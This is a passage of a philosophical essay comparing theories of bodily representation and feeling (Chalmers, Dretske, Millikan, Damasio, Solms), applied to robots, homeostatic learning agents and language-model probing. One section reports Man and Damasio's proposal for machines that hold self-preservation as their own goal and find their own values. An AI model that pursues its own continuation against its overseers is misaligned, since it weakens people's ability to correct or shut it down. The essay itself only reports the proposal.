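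Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separates the hard problem of consciousness from several problems he calls easy, such as explaining how people tell stimuli apart, direct their attention and report their mental states. The easy problems may take a century or two to solve, but researchers know what a solution would look like, because each is about how a system performs some function, and specifying a mechanism that performs it is a complete answer. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with experience, or why there is "something it is like" to be the person, in Thomas Nagel's phrase.

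Chalmers compares explaining feeling with explaining genes. Biologists showed how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepted this but said they hadn't explained how DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene". But Chalmers argues that someone who accepts a full account of how the brain detects and reports an injury can still ask why the injury hurts without misunderstanding anything.

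The problem of what makes a state about something is different from the hard problem of consciousness. Chalmers counts a system's access to its own internal states among the easy problems, and *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his reply to critics, adds internal monitoring. A complete theory of how the brain keeps track of the body would therefore leave the hard problem unsolved. Hutto and Myin's "hard problem of content" has a similar name, but a good enough theory of biological function could solve it, whereas Chalmers thinks no account of functions alone could solve the hard problem of consciousness.

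### Monitoring without feeling

The body can monitor and regulate one of its own states without the person feeling anything, as it does with blood pressure. Receptors in the walls of the large arteries fire faster when pressure stretches them, and the brainstem responds by slowing the heart and widening the blood vessels. Many people live for years with dangerously high blood pressure without noticing.

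The system can also make mistakes. If a tight collar presses on the receptors in the neck, the brainstem may respond as if blood pressure had risen, and a susceptible person may faint. On Millikan's theory, and plausibly on Neander's, the receptors have misrepresented the pressure. The person feels faint but never feels high blood pressure. So if these theories are right, a state can represent the body, correctly or incorrectly, without anyone feeling it.

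Burge would deny that the receptors represent anything, as would Hutto and Myin. On their view, the example shows only that regulation isn't enough for feeling. But psychologists have found that people can perceive things without being aware of them, and Burge counts perception as representation.

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives a further example. A lecturer's bladder fills throughout a long lecture, but the lecturer feels the need to urinate only at the end, when they can do something about it. The bladder is hardly any fuller than it was a minute earlier, but the brain now gives its condition higher priority. Whether the lecturer feels the need therefore probably depends on more than how full the brain represents the bladder as being.

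### Feeling as a kind of content

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye hold that a feeling is a representation of the right sort. On this view, which Coninx calls strong representationalism, what a pain represents completely determines how it feels. The view is attractive because causes, functions and history seem able to explain what a state represents, so the same theory would also explain how it feels.

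The unfelt signals about blood pressure don't refute this, because neither Tye nor Dretske thinks that people feel everything their brains represent. Tye requires the content to be "poised", or ready to influence beliefs and desires. The content needn't involve concepts, so a baby can feel thirsty without the concept of water. Dretske requires a felt state to supply information to a system that can learn and form beliefs. A signal that only makes the brainstem slow the heart meets neither requirement.

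Chalmers would ask why content in that position should feel like anything. He asks this about Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, on which the contents of consciousness are those the brain makes available to many specialised processes at once. A surgeon could reroute the signals from a patient's arteries so that she simply finds herself believing her blood pressure is high, and sits down. She might also feel something, but a description of the new wiring doesn't imply that she would.

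Representationalists can reply that feeling thirsty is the same thing as having a certain content in a certain role, so there aren't two things to connect. Similarly, someone who accepts that water is H₂O has no reason to ask why H₂O is accompanied by water. This is a respectable answer, and it doesn't need the identity to be obvious from the meanings of the words. But the identity commits representationalists to the strong claim that every difference in how two bodily states feel is a difference in their content or role.

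That claim faces trouble with pain. Dretske or Millikan can treat pain without damage as a false alarm and need say nothing more about its content. A representationalist about feeling also has to find a content that varies as the pain does, including when the pain eases because the person is with someone they love. Some representationalists say pain also represents the damage as bad for the person. This fits pain asymbolia, since patients with the condition could still represent the damage without representing it as bad. They then have to explain what makes a brain state represent badness, rather than just cause the person to pull away.

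The earlier dispute about thirst also matters here. If Neander's theory of content is correct, thirst feels as it does because it represents salty blood, and if Millikan's is, because it represents a need for water. Paying close attention to one's thirst doesn't help decide between them. Representationalists can fairly reply that a feeling needn't reveal everything about its content, just as looking at water doesn't reveal its chemistry. But then they can't use the feeling to find out what the content is, and need a theory of content established on other grounds.

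Dretske thought that content depends on history, and he accepted that Swampman, the accidental copy of a dehydrated man, would therefore feel nothing, even though he would drink eagerly. It is much harder to believe that Swampman isn't thirsty than that his neurons aren't about water, which is a claim about how to apply a technical term. Tye avoids this consequence by basing content on what a state would covary with in optimal conditions, but then he needs to say which conditions are optimal for a creature with no past.

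### Content as a product of consciousness

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality reverse the order of explanation. They hold that conscious states are about things because of what it is like to be in them, and that any content other states have comes from some connection with conscious ones.

Searle defends a version of this in his review of Damasio for The New York Review of Books. He argues that someone in a dreamless sleep still believes George Washington was the first US president because their brain can produce that belief in conscious form, for instance if somebody wakes them and asks. He holds that an unconscious mental state is just this capacity, so brain processes that lack it, such as the release of chemicals between neurons, aren't mental.

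On this test, a dehydrated sleeper may have unconscious thirst, since the same condition would make them feel thirsty on waking. The signals about blood pressure fail the test because they cannot become conscious. Searle would say that physiologists who describe these signals as being about blood pressure are speaking as if the signals had content, much as people say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold.

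The test has a gap, because many things that can produce conscious thirst, such as a salty meal or an injection of the right hormone, aren't unconscious thirst. Searle has to answer that the brain can produce the unconscious state itself in a conscious form. But we seem to need a way to identify the unconscious state's content before we can say that it is the same belief, or the same thirst, as a conscious one.

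Experience also seems unlikely to determine content as well as the theory requires. Air hunger is intense, but the experience doesn't determine which gas it is about, and the pilot's euphoria may not be about anything. A defender could plausibly reply that air hunger is about whatever the person experiences as lacking, which is simply air. But that content is less specific than physiologists need to explain why the diver passed out.

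Some explanations that involve unfelt states seem to require those states to have content. We naturally explain the fainting by saying that the brainstem got the blood pressure wrong. Searle can instead give a purely causal account, in which the collar pressed on a receptor and the heart slowed, but this doesn't explain why the response would have been appropriate if the pressure really had been high. He could explain that by adding the receptors' function, but he would then be using most of Millikan's theory while declining to call the result content.

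### Damasio's argument from usefulness

In *What's So Hard About Understanding Consciousness?*, a 2022 Nautilus conversation with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, Damasio calls the hard problem an obstruction and says that it doesn't really exist. He says homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain are conscious by nature. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) describe these feelings as the events with which consciousness began, and say that the mixing of nerve and body comes closest to explaining experience.

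His reason is that they would otherwise be of no value to us. Closer to Truth's *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* quotes him as saying that their conscious nature "was their passport into natural selection". Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. A homeostatic feeling evaluates the body's state for the organism, as going well or badly.
2. The evaluation is useful because the organism can act on it deliberately, and not just by reflex.
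3. An organism can act deliberately on an evaluation only if it knows about it.
4. An organism that knows about its own state in this way is conscious of it.
5. So the organism feels the evaluation.

The argument depends on what "knows" means. If it means that the evaluation is available to whatever part of the brain makes plans, the third step is reasonable, but explaining availability is one of Chalmers's easy problems, and the fourth step goes from availability to experience without justification. If it means that the organism experiences the evaluation, the fourth step is trivial, but the third assumes what the argument was supposed to show, that an evaluation nobody experienced couldn't guide deliberate action.

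In the same conversation, Seth makes the related point that mechanisms could, at least conceptually, regulate the body and guide behaviour unconsciously. Damasio replies with his distinction between feelings and emotions, which doesn't answer Seth. Defining feelings as experiences rules out unconscious feelings, but an unconscious state might still do what feelings do.

The appeal to natural selection doesn't close the gap either. Selection can explain why a useful trait spreads once some animals have it. Flying helps birds escape from cats, which is a good reason for wings to have spread, but this doesn't explain how a wing produces lift. The hard problem is more like the question about lift.

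Damasio's other response is that Chalmers asks the wrong question. The review *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* quotes Damasio as objecting to the question of why physical processes "in the brain" produce experience, since the rest of the body contributes too. He may be right about the body, but Chalmers's 1995 paper asks why "physical processing" should give rise to an inner life, without limiting this to the brain. The question is just as hard to answer when the rest of the body is included.

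In the review, Lars-Gunnar Lundh also suggests that on Damasio's view there is no gap between a feeling and what it is a feeling of, so nobody feels tired and then finds out that they were wrong. This idea might seem to join the two problems, and it is true in the sense that a person who feels hungry really does feel hungry. But a person can feel hungry without being short of energy, as Matthen's examples of hunger at the usual lunchtime show. Damasio needs that possibility of error if feelings are to portray the body.

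### Whether experience requires a sense of self

Damasio's view is hard to assess partly because he uses "consciousness" for more than experience. In *Self Comes to Mind*, he defines it as a state of mind that includes knowledge of one's own existence and surroundings. Block (2010) objects in *The Inflated Self*, a review of that book, that self-awareness and experience are different. Reflective self-awareness is a sophisticated achievement that may be unique to humans, whereas many animals presumably have experiences.

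Block draws on an experiment by Rafi Malach. One group of people looked at pictures and judged their own emotional reactions. Another group sorted the same pictures into categories as fast as they could. The second group rated their self-awareness as low, and the brain circuits that people use to examine their own reactions were inhibited during the task. Presumably they still saw the pictures, perhaps vividly. Dreams are similarly full of experience, but Damasio's definition makes them paradoxical because dreamers have little grasp of where they are.

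These examples count against the view that experience requires a demanding sort of self-awareness. Damasio could say that it requires only a minimal self, such as a background feeling of being alive, and that people keep this when they are absorbed in a task. Block complains that Damasio conflates this minimal self with the more demanding one. Damasio's later work puts feelings first, which reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In 2026 he told Nautilus that consciousness is about knowing that you are an individual. When the interviewer pointed out that people on psychedelics often report more consciousness as their sense of a single self dissolves, he replied that this was only knowledge about the world.

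Block's distinction matters for the hard problem because a theory of the self could succeed without addressing that problem. Damasio and Damasio, in *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, say that the great mystery of consciousness is how biology constructs the self that has experiences. Continuous signals from one body may well explain why a person's thoughts and perceptions all seem to belong to the same individual, but they don't explain why that individual has any experience at all.

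### Solms and the function of feeling

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, gives the most detailed reply to Chalmers in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019). He argues that Chalmers chose the wrong function. People can see and learn without awareness, so Solms thinks an account of vision or memory will never explain experience. He claims that affect, meaning pleasant or unpleasant feelings, is different because it is always conscious, asking "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling".

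Solms builds on Jaak Panksepp, who argued that feelings arise in the brainstem and the limbic circuits connected with it. Some of the evidence comes from children born without a cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with five such children and their families, and saw the children laugh with familiar adults and show preferences for particular toys and tunes. Surgeons have also produced sudden strong feelings in patients by stimulating structures deep in the brain, and the patients could describe what they felt. Their reports are better evidence of feeling than the children's behaviour, but these patients had a cortex, so the reports don't show that deeper structures can produce feelings alone. All this evidence is about where feelings arise, so Solms needs a further argument to show that the function of affect can't occur without experience.

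The function Solms has in mind is guiding choices when reflexes no longer work. Breathing harder normally corrects the gases in the blood, but not in a burning building. An animal trapped there has to try something new and find out whether each attempt is helping before it suffocates. According to Solms, it can tell because its air hunger gets better or worse as it moves.

Solms and colleagues connect this function to feeling through three features. First, affect has a value, good or bad, that holds only from the organism's point of view. A lack of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe, so affect is subjective. Second, needs differ in kind. If being 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated added up to 16/20 of "total need", an animal could reduce the total by avoiding the flames and then die for lack of air. The brain therefore has to keep its needs in separate categories, and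 categories differ in quality, as weight differs from height. Third, an animal can't act on every need at once, so it gives priority to one. They conclude that a feeling is a subjective, qualitative state that has priority over others, and that there must be something it is like to be a system that has one.

Each feature is plausible, but the words "subjective" and "qualitative" mean one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion. A drought is bad for a tree but not for the universe. A car's dashboard has separate warnings for oil and fuel, because no amount of fuel makes up for a lack of oil, and it could show the more urgent warning first. Few people infer that the tree or the car has experiences. Solms and colleagues say that they are using these terms in their most deflationary senses. That makes the premises easy to accept, but they then don't imply that there is something it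 is like to be the system.

The mathematics in the 2019 paper has the same limitation. It uses a quantity called free energy, which depends on the prediction error, e, and on the precision, ω, that the system assigns to it. For a single signal,

F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

The system reduces F by adjusting ω at the rate

dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

so ω settles at 1/e². If the error grows from 0.5 to 2, precision falls from 4 to 0.25, and the system becomes much less confident. Solms identifies this adjustment with affect, so that people feel rising uncertainty about a need as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. He then writes that none of this can go on in the dark. But navigation software can also lower its confidence in a signal as errors grow, and nothing in the equations implies that it minds. Solms would reply that the software has no needs of its own and that much of the human nervous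 system sets its precision automatically, without feeling. Whatever makes the difference must then be something other than the adjustment of ω.

He does argue that feelings have effects. If one person's red looked like another's green, both could live well. But a person who enjoyed being burned and hated being fed wouldn't live long. This is a good reason to think that pleasure and pain influence behaviour, because otherwise it would be a coincidence that useful things tend to feel good. Chalmers can agree, however, since he allows that experience may have a function. And Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that the comparison shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, there are limits on how it can feel.

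In 2019 Solms went further and conceded that non-conscious "feelings" could conceivably do the same job if evolution had found another way, just as animals can get about without legs. He added that this doesn't show that vertebrates do it without consciousness. That is true, and sensible as biology, but the concession gives up the claim that would have answered Chalmers, that explaining this function automatically explains experience. Solms and colleagues have since moved back towards the stronger claim. They cite Nagel's agreement that an "affective zombie", a being with all the functions of affect and no experience, is logically impossible. This is true by definition if "affect" already means something felt, but it still needs an argument if "affect" means evaluating and prioritising needs.

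Solms also denies that the brain produces experience. He thinks both are appearances of one underlying process, and compares them to lightning and thunder. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* interprets the comparison to mean that an electrical discharge underlies both lightning and thunder. Physicists can explain how the discharge heats the air and makes a bang, but Solms would still need a similar explanation of how the process that evaluates needs comes to appear as thirst.

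### Seth and the living body

Seth agrees with Damasio that consciousness depends on the body, and grounds it in the need of living things to stay alive. They disagree about the role of prediction. Seth hypothesizes that the brain's predictions about the world and the body make up the contents of experience, whereas Damasio thinks an organism with access to signals from inside its body would be conscious even if it predicted nothing.

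If Seth is right, representing a body isn't enough for feeling, since a system could have an accurate model of a body without having to keep one alive. But regulating a living body isn't enough either, because people don't feel the control of their blood pressure, though it is essential to life. Seth rejects the idea that all living things are conscious, so being alive can be at most one of the conditions.

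Seth doesn't claim that life solves the hard problem. He prefers to work on what he calls the real problem of explaining why a particular pattern of brain activity goes with a particular experience. He hopes that as researchers explain the properties of consciousness one at a time, the hard problem will dissolve. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, similarly separate the hard problem from the "mapping problem" of working out which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. People who disagree completely about what consciousness is can work together on the mapping, as long as they accept that there is a mapping to discover.

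Researchers could start with the lecturer's bladder, recording the brain of someone whose bladder is steadily filling and comparing the minutes before and after a toilet becomes available. If the signals about the bladder stayed the same while the feeling appeared, the feeling would seem to depend on how the brain uses the signals and not only on what they represent. That would be progress on the mapping problem, and Tye could welcome it, since he already thinks a content has to play the right role. Chalmers would still ask why that role comes with a feeling.

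### Which solution would carry over

Of these positions, only representationalism would let a theory of content solve the hard problem, and that theory would still need to be combined with a theory of the role the content must play. If Dretske or Tye is right, explaining what thirst represents and how the rest of the mind uses that representation would fully explain how thirst feels. Current evidence counts against the simple version, in which pain represents tissue damage, and nobody has yet found a content that fits pain better without including what pain makes people do.

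If phenomenal intentionality is correct, explaining why thirst feels as it does would also explain what thirst represents. But Searle still regards the question of how the brain causes consciousness as unanswered, so on his view we can't explain content until we solve that harder problem. Biologists would also need a term other than "misrepresentation" for what goes wrong when a tight collar makes someone faint.

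Damasio and Solms hope to explain feeling through the evaluation of the body's needs. If that evaluation couldn't occur without experience, explaining it would solve the hard problem, and a theory of content might form part of the explanation. But neither has shown that the evaluation requires experience. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect a theory of representation to explain what thirst is about and when it is mistaken, but not why a thirsty animal feels anything.

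## Artificial agents that monitor their own condition

A theory that explains what a bodily state represents, but not why it is felt, should apply equally well to machines that feel nothing. Such theories are also easier to compare in machines, because an engineer can read a machine's estimate of its own condition and then measure that condition directly. The example of a delivery robot with a draining battery is enough to distinguish most of the theories.

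### A robot with a draining battery

Suppose the robot's motors run straight off its battery. As the battery drains, its voltage falls and the robot slows down. The slowing covaries with the charge, but nothing in the robot uses it, so the slowing is like the pilot's failing judgement. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, mention that a robot vacuum cleaner might lower its top speed when its battery is low so that it can run for longer, much as a dog with little energy lies down. The two robots could look the same from outside, but only the vacuum cleaner needs a signal about its battery and a controller that responds to it.

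The engineers now add a voltmeter and a rule that sends the delivery robot to its charger when the reading falls below 11.5 volts. Later they replace the rule with software that estimates the remaining charge from the voltage, the current, the temperature and the charge used since the battery was last recharged. A route planner compares this estimate with the charge each trip will use. Most theories of representation were meant for animals, but they extend to the robot roughly as follows.

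| Theory | Slowing motors | Voltmeter and rule | Estimate and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske and Neander (function of indicating or responding) | Nothing | Represents voltage or charge | Represents charge |
| Millikan (what makes the response helpful) | Nothing | Represents a need to recharge | Represents charge |
| Klein (commands) | Nothing | Orders a recharge | Describes the charge |
| Gładziejewski (a usable, correctable model) | Nothing | Nothing | Represents charge |
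| Burge (constancy) | Nothing | Registers voltage | Possibly represents charge |
| Hutto and Myin (social practices) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Theories of representation disagree about whether a voltmeter represents a battery's charge when a low reading sends a robot back to its charger. Ramsey could call the voltmeter a relay, like a gun's firing pin. The robot's rule responds to voltage, which also falls when the robot climbs a ramp, because the motors draw more current through the battery's internal resistance. If the current rises by 10 amps and the resistance is 0.1 ohms, the voltage falls by 1 volt, perhaps from 12.2 to 11.2, and the robot turns back with plenty of charge left. The voltmeter measured the voltage correctly. Its signal was wrong only if it represented the battery's charge, as it does on Millikan's theory, because going to the charger helps only when the charge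 is low.

The charge estimate avoids this error because the software allows for the current. The estimate stays about the same on the ramp and on the flat, which resembles the constancy that Burge looks for in perception. A weighted average of the readings would not meet his standard, but this correction is based on how current and resistance together affect the voltage.

Suppose the robot's estimate of its charge is 60% when the true charge is 40%, and the planned trip needs 50%. The planner calculates a margin of 10 points and sends the robot out, and the robot stops four-fifths of the way there. The mistaken estimate explains why a sound planner produced a bad trip, since setting out would have been right with 60% in the battery. An engineer could trace every current in the circuit without mentioning this mistake. The mistake is also distinct from the breakdown, because the estimate would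 have been just as wrong on a trip that needed only 30%, which the robot would have completed.

On the structural view, a single battery reading lacks the structure of a map, so the planner has to supply it. If the planner stores how much charge each stretch of road uses, it can simulate a trip before the robot moves and compare the battery's actual drain with the forecast along the way. If the voltage fell too fast on the first stretch, the robot could revise its estimate and turn back in time. Hutto and Myin could accept all of this as a description of the engineering while holding that "60%" is true or false only for the people who read it on a screen.

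### Whether the function is the robot's own

Several entries in the table depend on the voltmeter or the estimate having a function, which engineers gave it. Dretske distinguished functions that people assign to things from functions that things have regardless of what anyone wants. This distinction seems important for a gauge that only lights up a display, because nothing uses the display once the people leave, but the robot's planner uses the estimate whether or not anyone is watching.

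Sheepdogs are a useful comparison, because farmers bred them for the farmers' own purposes, yet nobody concludes that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep belongs to the farmer. A defender of Dretske could reply that dogs already had eyes with natural functions before anyone bred them. The robot has no such past, but it could acquire one. Suppose its software adjusts the estimate after every trip, so that being stranded makes later estimates lower. The robot would then have its current settings because of what had worked for it, which is close to what Dretske wanted from learning.

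The engineers would still have decided what counts as working, so the robot's goals may be theirs even if the estimate is, in a reasonable sense, the robot's. This matters for deciding whose interests the robot serves, but much less for whether the estimate is wrong, because the robot runs out of charge in the same place whether the goals are its own or the engineers'.

### Robots that learn their own shape

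In 2006, roboticists at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together, unlike the delivery robot, whose designers wrote its model. The robot made a random movement, and its software produced 15 candidate models of its body that could explain the resulting tilt readings. The software then looked for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot tried that next. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to plan a way of walking. The robot moved forward, though not exactly as far as the model predicted. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot could use the same process to detect that the leg was shorter and plan a new gait.

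The robot couldn't check its models against a drawing of itself. But across 30 runs, models that disagreed more also tended to be less accurate, so the disagreement gave the robot some evidence of error before any plan had failed. This partly meets Gładziejewski's requirement that a system be able to detect its own mistakes.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the tilt sensors with a single camera. A robot arm with four joints moved through its whole range while the camera took 12,000 small images. The software learned from these images to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any set of joint angles. It then used this model to guide the arm along a spiral and to targets without hitting obstacles. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the camera's images no longer matched the model's predictions. Retraining on between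 10 and 10,000 new images brought the predictions closer to the damaged arm's shape.

Such a model may represent only pictures of the arm, not the arm itself. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a good fit to images does not establish that a model has the joints and their movements right, so they used separate measurements of the arm's tip to locate the joint axes. On a real arm with six joints, their model's median error in placing the tip was 6.4 mm, while a standard model, even after calibration, was typically 11.7 mm out. Hu and colleagues can answer that their arm used its model to reach places in space, which depends more on how well the model matches the body than on how well it matches the pictures. But *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) points out that their method relied on clean white backgrounds. In a cluttered room, the software might misrepresent a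 chair leg as part of the robot's body.

A robot can recover from damage with or without a self-model, so recovery alone doesn't prove that it has one. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides most of the research into two approaches. In one, the robot learns a model of how its body now moves, and in the other, it searches for a movement that works, without first modelling its body. Searching often assumes that the damaged robot still behaves much like a simulation of the intact one, whereas self-modelling can handle very large changes.

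A better test would be to shorten one leg in an undamaged robot's stored model and leave the real leg alone. If the robot began to walk in a way that suited the shorter leg, the model would be guiding it. This experiment is very hard to do with a person's expectations about their own body.

### Agents with something to keep in range

An artificial agent needs quantities to regulate before one bodily state can be worse for it than another. A model of its arm alone doesn't make a bent arm worse than a straight one. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes regulating variables such as energy, heat and motor strain, each with a preferred range. The agent incurs a penalty when a variable leaves its range, and the variables can also change how readily the agent tries something new.

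Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a common way to train such agents. As *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines it, the reward is the perceived reduction in the distance from a set point. For a single reading s with set point s*, a simple version is

reward = |s(before) − s*| − |s(after) − s*|

If the set point is 80% and the battery reading rises from 50% to 60%, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20, and the agent earns a reward of 10 points. The reward depends on the perceived charge, so the agent would earn the same 10 points if a faulty gauge drifted from 50% to 60% while the actual charge stayed the same. Training therefore teaches the agent to improve its body's condition only to the extent that the readings track it.

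Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, separates having information about a body from using it. In this simulation, an agent without any reward moves around a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Its bodily condition, u, improves near the top and worsens near the bottom, but it receives only a limited readout of u:

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

This readout is nearly flat at the extremes. When u rises from 0 to 1, b goes from 0.50 to 0.73, but when u rises from 3 to 4, b goes only from 0.95 to 0.98. The surroundings are easier to predict towards the right, so the top right-hand corner is best on both counts.

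Every version of the agent learned to predict how its moves would affect its body. In the full version, training also pushed its choices towards the moves with the best predicted effects. Over 30 runs, this agent spent a median of 69.0% of its time in the top-right ninth of the grid. An agent without that link to action spent 38.4% of its time there and visited the bottom of the grid more often, although it too predicted the effects of its moves well. Dretske could say that both agents represent their bodies, since training shaped both sets of predictions to be accurate. Millikan would have more doubt about the second agent, because its predictions did so little to guide it. (Neither agent learned entirely from its own readout, since the simulator calculated the correct answers for training from the true value of u.)

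*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) describes a theoretical machine in which one bodily signal can redirect all the processors at once. About 17 million processors compete to broadcast a message to all the others. When fuel runs low, a Fuel Gauge processor submits messages with an increasingly negative value, and once one of them wins, the other processors must work to make the value less negative. The infant machine cries, its mother supplies fuel, and a pointer to the message becomes the machine's internal word for the pain of hunger. The message can contain nothing but its source, time and value. At first, then, it is more like an order to act than a description of the fuel tank, though it doesn't specify which action to take. Blum and Blum assume as an axiom that the machine has an experience when its processors unpack such a message, so its hunger is not evidence that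 broadcasting a signal produces feeling.

Lim and Yalçin suggest a more modest hub. A designer could route a robot's low-battery signal to a red warning light through an artificial insula that also receives signals of other problems, such as being stuck, instead of wiring the battery straight to the light. They doubt that a ready-made table of bad states and responses would make a robot feel anything. Patient B kept his feelings without an insula, which is a reason to doubt that an artificial one would make a robot feel anything either. But the hub does change what the light could represent. If the light comes on for either a low battery or a stuck wheel, it can at most mean that something is wrong.

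### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, criticize researchers for defining intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines with self-preservation as their own goal. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, these machines would be made of soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a cut could threaten them and they could detect and repair it. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to discover its basic goals and values instead of receiving them from a designer, and to have something equivalent to feelings.

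A machine has little use for signals about harm if nothing can harm it. But even for a machine that can be harmed, someone would have to choose self-preservation as the goal, and the machine would mainly learn how to pursue it. A fair reply is that natural selection did much the same for animals, but if so, having a designer no longer separates today's robots from living things.

Vulnerability doesn't guarantee representation either. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* calls a body vulnerable if the agent finds it harder to look after the body as its condition worsens. The delivery robot is vulnerable in this sense even before it has a voltmeter, because it gets to the charger more slowly as its battery runs down. The pilot is vulnerable too, because a lack of oxygen impairs the judgement needed to notice it.

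Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, put a vulnerability of this kind into software. Their network classifies handwritten digits, and the digits raise or lower its learning rate, so recognising them correctly helps the network control how well it learns. When the relation between images and labels changed over time, this network adapted better than one without the vulnerability, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. This is good evidence that vulnerability can be useful. But the network's classifications are about digits, and nothing in the basic arrangement requires it to represent its learning rate, even though that rate affects whatever it learns, as oxygen affects whatever the pilot thinks.

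More recently, Damasio has helped to apply the argument to multimodal language models, which handle images or sound as well as text. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models lack internal embodiment, defined as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. It also argues that they interpret "heat" without feeling warmth. This is a separate complaint, because a delivery robot that keeps an estimate of its battery charge has a little internal embodiment by this definition but presumably feels nothing.

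As part of their evidence, Kadambi and colleagues report that several models failed to recognise a human figure from dots marking its joints. One called the dots a constellation, and every model they show failed when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees. But newer models did better with the upright figure even though they had not gained an internal body, and Kadambi and colleagues expect more training to bring further improvement. This suggests that the failures had more to do with vision than with a missing model of the self.

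Their proposed tests are more relevant. A model would control an agent whose simulated energy and temperature vary, and would have to rest or look for food even when this interfered with its task. A rule such as "rest below 20%" could pass a simple version, so researchers would need a harder one. They might let the energy reading drift from the simulated energy while leaving other clues, such as the agent covering less ground with each step. An agent that came to rely on these clues over the reading would be tracking the energy itself.

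### An agent that could mistake its own needs

Solms and colleagues are developing an agent designed so that its representation of its body can differ from the body's actual state. The agent has three competing needs, which they do not name. A simulator stores the true state of the agent's body and surroundings. At each step, the agent receives only a restricted set of observations derived from that state and sends back only an action. Its reasoning therefore has no more direct access to its body than to the world. Solms and colleagues call the boundary between the agent's reasoning and the simulated state a Markov blanket, meaning that the two affect each other only through the observations and actions.

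From its observations, the agent infers how pressing each need is and which opportunities are nearby. It prioritizes the need that most increases its confidence that it will survive, and chooses a plan for meeting it. As it carries out the plan, it compares what happens with what it expected and adjusts, while fixed routines handle the other needs. The agent's model keeps the needs separate, even though the agent eventually has to compare plans by a single number.

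Zebrafish will return to a place where experimenters gave them cocaine, though the drug meets no nutritional need, and many scientists take such behaviour as a sign of feeling. Solms and colleagues predict, from their agent's design rather than from an experiment, that it would do something similar. Suppose signals that have always accompanied a chance to satisfy one of the agent's needs now occur in a place that offers nothing. The agent should infer that it can satisfy the need there, wrongly treat that need as its most pressing one, and keep going back until its unmet needs grow large enough to outweigh the misleading signals.

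If the prediction is correct, the error will be easier to establish than in the thirsty mice that responded to cold metal as if it were water, because researchers could read both the inferred need and the true one from the same program and wouldn't have to guess what the signal was for. The visits alone would be much weaker evidence. As Solms and colleagues point out, an agent whose faulty sensor registered the drug as food would also keep returning, until it ran out of fuel. They think the faulty sensor would involve no uncertainty and no experience. For representation, it is more useful to contrast an agent that simply acts on one signal with an agent that can weigh that signal against other evidence. A delivery robot with a stuck voltmeter could be either kind, depending on whether its software ever compares the reading with how far the robot has travelled.

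Solms and colleagues expect critics to object that programmers built in the whole mechanism. They reply that evolution programmed people too, and that it is unreasonable to demand behaviour with no program behind it. This reply is a good defence of the claim that the agent's inferences can be about its needs. The further claim that the agent would feel something rests on their separate argument that this kind of processing must be felt.

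The agent's uncertainty is harder to classify. Solms and colleagues describe it as felt, and it is the main influence on what the agent does in unfamiliar situations. Yet they note that the agent does not represent its uncertainty. Its beliefs are probability distributions, uncertainty is a property of those beliefs, and the agent adjusts when new observations arrive. So if the uncertainty were felt, the agent would be guided by a feeling it does not represent, which Dretske and Tye could not accept.

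The delivery robot could also represent how uncertain its battery estimate is, such as 60% give or take 5 points, or 60% give or take 20. The wider spread could make it stop for another reading, but the spread is still part of an estimate about the battery. If the robot also recorded that its recent estimates had been wrong by an average of 15 points, that record would be about its own estimating, and it could be false. The planner could use the record to require a margin of at least 15 points, in which case it would have found only 10 and kept the robot at its charger.

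## What language models represent of their own internal states

Researchers have looked in large language models for something like the delivery robot's record of its own errors. These models learn to predict the next piece of a text and then, through further training, to answer as an assistant. They have internal states, although they have no battery to monitor. Researchers with access to a model can measure and alter any of these states, which nobody can do with a thirsty mouse.

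For each token of a text (a word or part of a word), a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through dozens of layers before predicting the next token. Some patterns in these activations correlate with properties of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. To test whether the activations contain information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the activations alone.

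### Harding's three criteria

A successful probe shows that a model's activations covary with a property. This doesn't establish that they represent it, since the pilot's blue fingernails also covary with oxygen without representing it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a higher standard. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding takes these criteria from existing philosophical theories and works out how to test them.

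One of Harding's examples is a model that judges grammar and wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to tell nouns from verbs in some sentences and tries it on others. Harding measures the information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

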